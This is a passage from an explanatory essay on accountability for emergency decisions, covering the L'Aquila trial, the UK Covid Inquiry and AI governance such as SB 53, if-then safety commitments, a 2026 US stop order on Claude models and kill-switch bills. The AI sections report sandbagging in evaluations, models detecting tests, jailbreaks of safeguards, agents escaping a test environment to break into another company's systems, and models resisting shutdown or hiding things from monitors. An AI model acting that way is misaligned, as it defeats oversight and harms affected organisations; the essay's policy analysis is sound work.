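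Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. He found that they had assessed the risk superficially and given false reassurance. He accepted that some residents had stayed indoors because of that reassurance, when they would normally have gone outside after a tremor. Scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, but the judge had not convicted them for that. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It judged the experts by the science of 2009 and held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurance. Italy's highest court upheld the appeal court's decision a year later.

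Both courts said they were judging the defendants' conduct and not the earthquake, but they disagreed about six of the seven defendants. Officials completed the minutes of the meeting only after the earthquake, which must have made that conduct harder to judge. The case also went to trial only because the earthquake happened. If the shocks had died away, the meeting would have been just as brief and the interview just as wrong, but no prosecutor would have looked at either. When a forum examines only decisions that ended in disaster, officials learn to avoid missed threats and worry less about false alarms, even if the forum judges each case fairly.

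In January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, mayors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany told people to spend the night outdoors in case a strong earthquake followed a moderate one. No strong earthquake followed. The mayors may have had L'Aquila in mind, but they might have given the same warning anyway.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

Like the Rouleau inquiry in Canada, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry can report what went wrong but cannot punish anyone. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, published her report on political decisions in November 2025, after hearing 166 witnesses. Her verdict on the country's four governments was "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

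The Inquiry found that all four governments failed to see how serious the threat was in early 2020, partly because the health department gave misleading assurances. The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or even unnecessary. But it rejected the criticism that locking down at all was wrong, since governments had clear advice that too many people would die otherwise. It also criticised them for having no plan for ending the lockdown and for giving too little thought to its effects on children and vulnerable people.

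The report's summary said that modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The estimate came from a study by Knock and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London and from the evidence of Neil Ferguson, who worked on it. The study estimated that starting a week earlier would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent interval 15,900 to 38,400). On those figures, the earlier start would have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. That range covers the uncertainty within the model but not the chance that its assumptions were wrong.

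In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the summary in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The regulator objected that the word "established" overstated the certainty. Ferguson had also confirmed that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, so the 23,000 deaths were not the effect of moving the lockdown alone. The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about timing. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the medical researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, accusing the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact.

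In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that the word was too definitive and pointed out that the main report used more careful language. He said the Inquiry had since tightened its checks on statistics, and that the finding about delay rested on all the evidence, not on one model. He seems right about the general finding. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, infections more than triple in a week, so an earlier lockdown would very probably have saved many lives.

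But we can't judge from the number of lives lost through a delay whether ministers could have known to act sooner. On the model's timetable, voluntary measures would have started on 9 March. The BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, reports that the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. According to BBC News, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the Inquiry that scientists had been wrong to think they could control the epidemic precisely with milder measures. A minister who followed their advice may have acted reasonably, even if too late.

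The later failures are easier to criticise. Khoury and colleagues argue that Canada's courts have less reason to defer to a government the longer an emergency lasts, because the government has had more time to learn. By the same reasoning, ministers have a better excuse for acting a week late in March than for doing little contingency planning for a second wave.

### How the advice reached ministers

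A forum that judges ministers by what was known at the time has to find out who knew it. In 2020 most scientific advice to the UK government came through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, meeting 105 times over two years. SAGE gave ministers a single consensus view, which at first went to the government's emergency committee, COBR. In mid-March 2020 the government set up new ministerial groups, and Vallance told the Inquiry that until May it was less clear how scientific advice was reaching them, though scientists also presented it directly at the prime minister's office.

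Reaching a consensus also took time. The witness who estimated the doubling time complained that SAGE and its modelling group wanted matching estimates from several teams before confirming a figure. On 11 February, one research centre published an estimate of the proportion of infected people who would die, but the modelling group did not include one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. Requiring agreement protected ministers from one team's mistake, but it delayed the consensus estimate by more than two weeks.

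The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland often got their advice late or second-hand. Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, set up a separate advisory group partly because Scottish ministers could not question SAGE's members directly. SAGE invited a Welsh scientific adviser, but he did not attend because health was outside his job, so the Welsh government had nobody at SAGE's meetings until 11 February. The public health agency in Wales normally spoke to ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, could not rule out that he and his colleagues would have acted differently if they had heard from the agency directly. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's advice for its ministers until late April, when an adviser set one up after returning from sick leave.

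If advice never got past an official, it would be unfair to judge the ministers as though they had read it. But they can still be held accountable for not asking, and for relying on a system in which one person's illness could delay the advice. In its March 2026 response, the UK Government said that one of the failures of the period was not turning scientific advice into policy "in a transparent, methodical way".

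### What to write down before the outcome is known

The bodies that later review a decision need a record that nobody has rewritten in light of the outcome. The health director could write one in half an hour on Friday evening.

| Entry | What the director might write |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Leave the water on; tell people to boil it; shut it off and send tankers to the hospital; shut it off with no exceptions |
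| Evidence held | Eleven patients in one district and a broken main nearby; no laboratory result before Monday evening |
| Confidence | 30 per cent that the water is to blame, from 400 earlier breaks; a guess that the tankers can supply the hospital |
| Dissent | The chief engineer thinks the patients live upstream of the break, and would only tell people to boil the water |
| What would change the decision | A clean culture, or three new patients who have not drunk the water |

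The list of options lets the council see whether she compared real alternatives or included some only to reject them, as some people thought the 1976 swine flu memorandum did. The evidence entry should include what evidence she lacked and when she expected to get it, so that the council can ask whether she could have waited. If she also notes who told her each fact and when, nobody will later assume that she knew everything her staff knew.

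A public body that states its confidence as a number can learn from outcomes without judging any single decision unfairly by its result. Suppose a national agency estimates a 30 per cent chance of contamination when it shuts off a water supply. One clean test does not show that the estimate was wrong. But if the agency gives the same estimate for 40 shutdowns, the water should turn out to be contaminated in about 12 of them. If it is contaminated in only two, the agency has been overestimating the danger.

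The engineer's dissent shows what the director could have known and chose not to act on. The dissent may look brilliant on Thursday if he was right, so the record should include the director's reasons for disagreeing with him. A consensus statement that leaves such disagreements out makes the advice look more certain than it was. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that publishing SAGE's advice and evidence was the best protection against groupthink, because it invited other scientists to explain why the advice was wrong.

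When the director writes down what would change her decision, the council can judge her by a test that does not depend on the outcome. If three patients who had drunk only bottled water appeared on Saturday and she did nothing, she ignored the condition she had set, whatever the laboratory found on Monday.

Without such a record, an inquiry must rely on whatever survives. The Covid Inquiry has made public more than 7,000 documents from the time, including WhatsApp messages and private diaries, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. In Scotland, Sturgeon met a small group of ministers and advisers outside cabinet, and nobody took minutes. Cobham reports in *Covid inquiry latest* that the Inquiry struggled to establish what they had discussed.

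Officials may stop writing down their doubts if they expect to see them in the newspaper the next morning. The director could send the record to the town's auditor on Friday night, so that the auditor can check that nobody alters it, and publish it after the laboratory result. If a power lasts for years, waiting for the final outcome would keep the public from questioning the decision while it still mattered, so the law should also set a publication deadline.

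## How much evidence a government needs before acting on AI risk

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, until it performs well on large amounts of data. They cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. A model that helps a bank's programmers find faults in their software may also help a thief find them. A government may have to decide whether to restrict the model before anyone knows how much harm it could do.

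Governments deciding when to act on AI risk face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence comes slowly, they explain, partly because researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer. Companies also keep private much of what went wrong while they were developing a model, and a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. The best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years.

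In the invented town, the laboratory result would arrive on Monday whatever the health director did. Governments can't count on evidence about AI risk arriving without any action on their part, because the companies they might regulate hold much of it.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In August 2024 California's legislature passed the bill SB 1047. According to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, it would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to test them extensively, to be able to shut them down, and to report incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his view that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that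 the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them.

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, a group of seventeen researchers, published a more general argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a law passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They still wanted governments to act, and asked for more transparency, early warning of dangerous capabilities, and a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a particular harm, with responses. They also wanted research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

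Governments have good reasons to wait for more evidence. Early rules can target the wrong thing. Several AI rules may already do so, because they apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, and a training threshold may miss this. Restrictions also delay any benefits a model would have brought, for instance in medical research, and the patients who lose out will probably never know. A rule may also be hard to remove even if the danger turns out to be small.

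But this case depends on waiting to produce the evidence, which Casper and colleagues doubt. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a disaster without precedent leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it exploded. Companies that regulation would affect also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

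Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the document in court. Unless companies have a duty to keep such records, they have a reason not to create them, so a government that demands evidence before it regulates may wait for documents that nobody will write.

This is only partly true of AI, because companies publish a good deal voluntarily. Twelve of them issued or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, and outside researchers can study models whose weights are public. Some evidence will therefore be available without a law requiring it, but companies will choose much of what it covers.

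Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's calls for more research. The tobacco case shows that an industry can use such calls to delay regulation, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes them is wrong. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the 2024 article did not list. Readers needed to know about those ties, but they don't refute the article's argument.

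The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but see it as a reason to adopt process regulation. By July 2025 all seventeen researchers, with three colleagues, were urging governments to require more disclosure from major AI companies, protect outside researchers from legal threats and monitor harms after release. The main remaining disagreement is over how much evidence is needed to justify a restriction.

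### What a measure costs if the danger is absent

A rule that concerns only procedure can still impose a heavy burden. For example, if an outside laboratory must test every model before release and the test takes four months, the rule delays each release by four months. Asking how much of a burden each measure would impose if the danger turned out to be absent is therefore more useful than asking whether the measure concerns process or substance.

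| Measure | What it produces | Cost if there was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting whistleblowers | Warnings from staff | Some unfounded complaints |
| Reporting incidents | Records of failures | Staff time, and some risk of leaks |
| Testing before release | Evidence about one model | Fees, and delay while the test runs |
| Limiting who may use a model | Some evidence from the permitted users | Lost benefits for everyone else |
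| Banning a model | Almost no evidence about its use | All the benefits the model would have brought |

In the earlier two-period example, a dangerous activity cost 40 million a period and restricting it cost 10 million. If the probability of danger is only 5 per cent, restriction is not worthwhile, because it costs 10 million to avoid an average loss of 2 million. Now suppose a reporting duty would raise the chance of learning the truth before the second period from 20 to 60 per cent. Learning the truth saves 1.5 million on average, because the government can then restrict the activity only if it is dangerous. The duty is therefore worth 40 per cent of 1.5 million, or 600,000. If it costs less than that, the government should impose it, even though the evidence is far too weak to justify a restriction. This assumes that the government would restrict the activity if a report showed it was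 dangerous.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends a similar approach to individual AI systems. Assessors should justify the evidence they require by how severe and how reversible an error would be, and by what alternatives exist. Where possible, they should set the standard before the test, which makes it harder to change it after seeing the result.

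Even inexpensive measures, such as requiring companies to submit test results, can fail. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes *information capture*, in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. An agency with three engineers and ten thousand pages of test results may know less than one with a good summary, and it will probably have to ask the companies what the results mean.

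### California's reporting law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), discusses evidence-generating policy as well as evidence-based policy, because developers know much more about their models than governments or the public do. The California Legislature cited the report when it passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law does not require a shutdown mechanism or a fixed set of tests.

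The law covers *frontier developers*, who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places more requirements on *large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
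| Publish a report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

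SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to BillTrack50, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

Newsom's objection to rules based on size applies to this law too, because a small model could also be dangerous. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that it might need to cover smaller developers later. The problem matters less here than it would have in SB 1047, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold mostly has to do some paperwork. However, the state may not hear about a dangerous model below the threshold.

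The law's definition of an incident limits what the state can learn. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, as a critical incident only if death or injury results. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Safety investigators learn a great deal from near misses, but the law doesn't require developers to report most of them.

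The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and keeps them confidential, although it must publish an anonymous yearly summary. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and it keeps details from attackers. But it means the public must rely on officials, including the attorney general, who enforces the law, to question a company about a particular incident. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that reporting duties depend on someone at the receiving end who can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. Even a report that arrives within 24 hours is of little use if nobody in the office knows how to respond.

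### Commitments that depend on a test

An *if-then commitment* specifies in advance a dangerous capability, how to test a model for it, and which safeguards the developer must adopt if the model has it. For example, the capability might be giving a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Testers could compare how well novices do on harmless substitute tasks with and without the model. If the model helps them enough, the developer must protect the model's weights more closely, limit access and monitor how people use it.

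This is the kind of trigger Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for swine flu vaccination. People who disagree about whether or when a capability will appear can still agree on what should happen if it does. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies have put such commitments into their safety frameworks. Meta, for example, commits not to release a model that reaches its "high" risk level and to stop developing one that reaches "critical". In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had passed a threshold. Adding safeguards in such cases will cause some false alarms, but it prevents a company from avoiding its commitment just because a test was inconclusive.

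Tests of AI models are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that results before release are a poor guide to what models do in ordinary use, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Experiments have also found *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous capability, and a test detects 70 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught escape it by sandbagging, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 7.4 per cent. Repeating the same test would help little, because a model that escaped detection once would probably escape it again.

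A model can also pass the threshold between tests. Bengio and colleagues found that during 2025, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. Suppose a dangerous ability likewise triples in a year and a developer tests for it every six months. The ability can grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests, so the developer needs to raise the alarm at about 58 per cent of the dangerous level. If the safeguards take another six months to build, the alarm needs to come at a third of the dangerous level. Faster growth would require an even earlier alarm, which would lead to more false alarms.

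Even that margin is no guarantee, because some capabilities appear suddenly. A test just before release is also too late for dangers that arise when a company uses the model internally. But if the company plans to publish the weights, testing before release is better than testing afterwards, because published weights can never be recalled.

The third problem is that the company usually writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed. The health director could keep the water on by delaying tests of her patients, and a company under pressure to release a model has a similar temptation. Mengesha and colleagues note that thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Journalists and customers can damage a company's reputation, which counts as a consequence in Bovens's sense, but they can't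 make the company show them its test results.

### Anthropic changes its pledge

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a new model's dangers. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha and colleagues say any slowdown now depends on verifiable measures by its rivals.

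There is a reasonable argument for this change. If one company pauses and the others continue, the danger may barely fall, and the most careful company may lose its influence over how the technology develops. Mengesha and colleagues think that a firm with duties to its shareholders cannot bear such a loss alone. A conditional promise might even encourage other companies to join, if someone could check whether they had kept their side of it.

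But a pledge to pause matters mainly when competitors make pausing expensive. If every company waits for its rivals to pause, none of them will. Vermeule objected that a later Congress could simply repeal Ackerman's emergency scheme, and that objection is stronger against a rule that one company can rewrite by itself. Anthropic's change shows that outsiders who had relied on the pledge had no power to keep it in place, though it doesn't show that the company had broken its old policy or that its models had become too dangerous to develop.

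SB 53 partly corrects this. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the law, must not mislead the public about whether it does so, and must explain any material change. California can therefore penalise a company that ignores its own rules, but not one that weakens them openly and gives its reasons. To prevent that, the legislature would have to set minimum safeguards itself, and it would again need stronger evidence to require the expensive ones.

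### Preparing without a forecast

Most of these commitments cover what a company will do when a model passes a threshold, but not what the government will do. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers in another country, officials would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could order the computers' owner to switch them off.

Governments usually prepare by forecasting dangers, ranking them by likelihood and impact, and planning for those at the top. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, according to Mengesha and colleagues, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. These limits make sense for floods, which have long records. But nobody can say with confidence whether a new danger from AI falls within them, and officials may need more than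 two years to prepare for it. The public version of the assessment also treats AI as a chronic problem, not as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

A government can rank a danger correctly and still prepare badly for it. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19.

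Mengesha and colleagues instead recommend that governments monitor and adapt, as the Dutch do in water management. They want planners to ask which abilities would be useful across many possible crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely.

1. They chose four groups of crises: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. Within each group they looked for scenarios that differed in three respects, such as whether anyone intended the harm. This was meant to avoid the bias of an American list of fifteen planning scenarios, twelve of which concerned terrorism.
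2. They listed 65 things a government might need to do, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.
3. For each ability and scenario, they asked whether the ability was relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
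4. They applied several decision rules to the scores. One rule favoured abilities that helped in many scenarios without serious side effects. Another counted only those that could change the course of a crisis.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, and at most two people rated each one. Twelve of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. Governments seemed better able to improvise against biological and cyber attacks, where existing institutions could help, than against a loss of control over AI. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so a government lacking any one of them might fail.

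Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how likely the dangers are or how much risk to accept. The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five require at least moderate effectiveness and so apply much of the same test. The results differed under the rule that required decisive effectiveness, which mobilising institutions met in only 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a model in use met in 32 per cent. A government may therefore still need to spend its money differently depending on whether it wants to coordinate its response or stop the crisis.

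The method also involves some judgements about likelihood. It gives every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the result, as Mengesha and colleagues accept. They add that the method does not determine when a government should act, so the government would still need triggers.

The advice on coordination does not depend much on the scores. It is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check in advance which laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part. These steps cost so little that even a small chance of a crisis justifies them. Britain's 2026 review of all 23 of its national response capabilities would be a natural place to start, but no department is yet responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require.

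### China's graded emergencies

China handles sudden dangers through a general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. Officials grade most emergencies on four levels of severity, which determine how senior the people in charge must be. They issue warnings in four colours. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. According to Bengio and colleagues, China also published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework that year, with non-binding guidance on types of risk and how to counter them.

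With this approach, officials don't have to invent a chain of command during a crisis. But they grade industrial accidents mainly by deaths, injuries and losses, and thirty deaths are enough for the highest level. A model that escaped its developer's control but hurt nobody would rank low on such a scale, just as it might not count as a critical incident in California. Early warning needs other measurements, such as what the model can do and where copies of it are running. A comparison of countries by Casper and colleagues in February 2025 found that China already protected whistleblowers and required developers to register models, but did not require developers to report incidents.

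Chinese officials answer mainly to more senior officials and to the Communist Party. Their superiors can demand an explanation and dismiss them, which is accountability in Bovens's sense. But a local official who expects blame for a serious emergency has a reason to grade it too low, and Chinese courts and journalists have little power to find out.

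## Powers to stop an AI model in an emergency

A *stop order* is a government order to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI model. In June 2026 the United States government in effect issued one. It had no law written for the purpose, so it used its power over exports. Legislators and companies have since proposed laws for such orders, but disagree about how great the danger must be to justify one and who should decide.

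### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's two newest and most powerful models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

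The department used an *"is informed" letter*, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department fairly regularly sends such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, without public comment. But the department had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, or applied such a letter to all foreigners.

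The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department eased the restriction on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

### What the government had seen

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Press reports named the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could have made a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly sent the letter as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

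Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said that the government already knew about these vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds two versions. A security researcher who had seen the work said it was defensive research, not a jailbreak. One news report, based on a single source, said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it. Rozenshtein and Hoefer also differ on which model was involved. Rozenshtein writes that the tester got round Fable's safeguards, while Hoefer writes that the safeguards were Mythos's.

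Each of these dangers calls for a different measure. If the safeguards were weak, Anthropic could have repaired them or switched off the model's cyber abilities. If a foreign group was copying the model, the company could have closed that group's accounts. Withdrawing the models from everyone would be justified only if no narrower measure could contain the danger.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a danger. Hoefer calls Anthropic's argument an *incremental-risk* approach, which counts only the risk a model adds to what other tools already make possible. Suppose attackers using a model do $6 million of damage a day, and withdrawing it costs its honest users $2 million a day. If the attackers have no other tool, withdrawing the model is clearly worthwhile. If they could carry out 80 per cent of the same attacks with a rival model, withdrawal prevents only $1.2 million of damage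 a day, less than it costs. On these figures, the order to withdraw makes sense only if attackers could do less than two thirds of the same damage with other tools.

Under a *capability-based* approach, a dangerous capability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks the case for this approach is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. The approach is also easier to administer, since officials need to know only what one model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that a government could call sensitive. If officials restrict only one of several similar models, they need to explain why they chose that one.

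The United States already had people who could examine such questions at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests frontier models before release, under agreements with the main developers, and has studied what the models can do without their safeguards. Hoefer points out that there was no published standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

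### Whether using a model is exporting it

American export rules cover technology as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, this can legally count as an export to France, called a *deemed export*. The question in June was whether a foreigner who asks Claude a question and reads the answer has received an export.

The government's strongest case concerns the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy, so giving the weights to a foreigner would probably be an export. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers and its customers never see them, so a rule about weights would apply to some of its employees and hardly anyone else.

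Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that access alone counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and the department said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. It has also treated cloud computing, in which customers use software on somebody else's machines, as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law. Rozenshtein notes that the House thought the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered such access.

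The department could answer that access lets people copy a model indirectly. In *distillation*, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers of doing this. The essay replies that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its original code, though slowly and imperfectly, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude the finished program.

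Rozenshtein suggests arguing instead that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not specify any kind of answer.

The department would probably have lost on the reasons it gave. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it restricted people of every foreign nationality. It also did not say which military-intelligence uses the models served. Its other authority, a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits the danger better but does not settle whether access to the models counts as an export.

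### How the June order compares with other emergency measures

Officials issued the order quickly and lifted it when they no longer wanted it, but it fell well short of the standards that apply to other emergency powers. The Canadian government, for example, had to give Parliament its reasons for declaring the 2022 emergency within seven sitting days. The Commerce Department published no reasons, and even the leaked letter did not explain why the danger called for the measure.

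Secrecy also harmed the government's case. The government had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic. Just Security argued that the department could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. The department could have done this without describing the jailbreak.

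Letters of this kind normally stay in force until the department changes or withdraws them. Officials therefore chose when to end the restriction and had no deadline for defending it. Members of Congress could ask questions, but the order would not lapse if officials didn't answer. The law did not require an investigation afterwards.

Court review was also weak. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part people normally use to sue an agency. A challenger must therefore show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech sued only a week before the department lifted the order, and a court may decline to rule on a measure that has already ended, as the dispute over emission limits for steel mills showed.

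The public evidence from June is not enough to determine how serious the jailbreak was, and therefore whether the order was a false alarm. A later investigation with access to the demonstration could have determined this.

### The proposals that followed

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers then reported incidents of their own. None caused deaths or damage on the scale that most proposed laws call catastrophic, but they showed that a model could attack a real organisation without anyone telling it to.

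Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The text is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, so the incident explains when the bill was introduced better than it explains the bill's contents. In August the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) published an interview in which Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill that year, saying that advanced models were already hacking other companies.

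In October the press reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft law, the AEGIS Act. In November a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom proposed giving California the power to stop an AI model in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the plan as an answer to the federal government's failure to regulate. The European Union already has a relevant law, the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task.

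| | AI Kill Switch Act | Draft AEGIS Act | California report | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model has resisted a shutdown, hidden something from its monitors, pursued an unintended goal, or unintentionally caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | The Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate |
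| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | State officials | The Commission |
| Does it bind at once? | Yes | Only after the judge rules | Yes | The company must comply or risk a fine |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, without pausing the order; to a court within 60 days | Ordinary appeal to a higher court | To a court, which can suspend the order | To the EU's courts |
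| Duration | No limit | No limit reported | Until the imminent danger has passed | No fixed limit |
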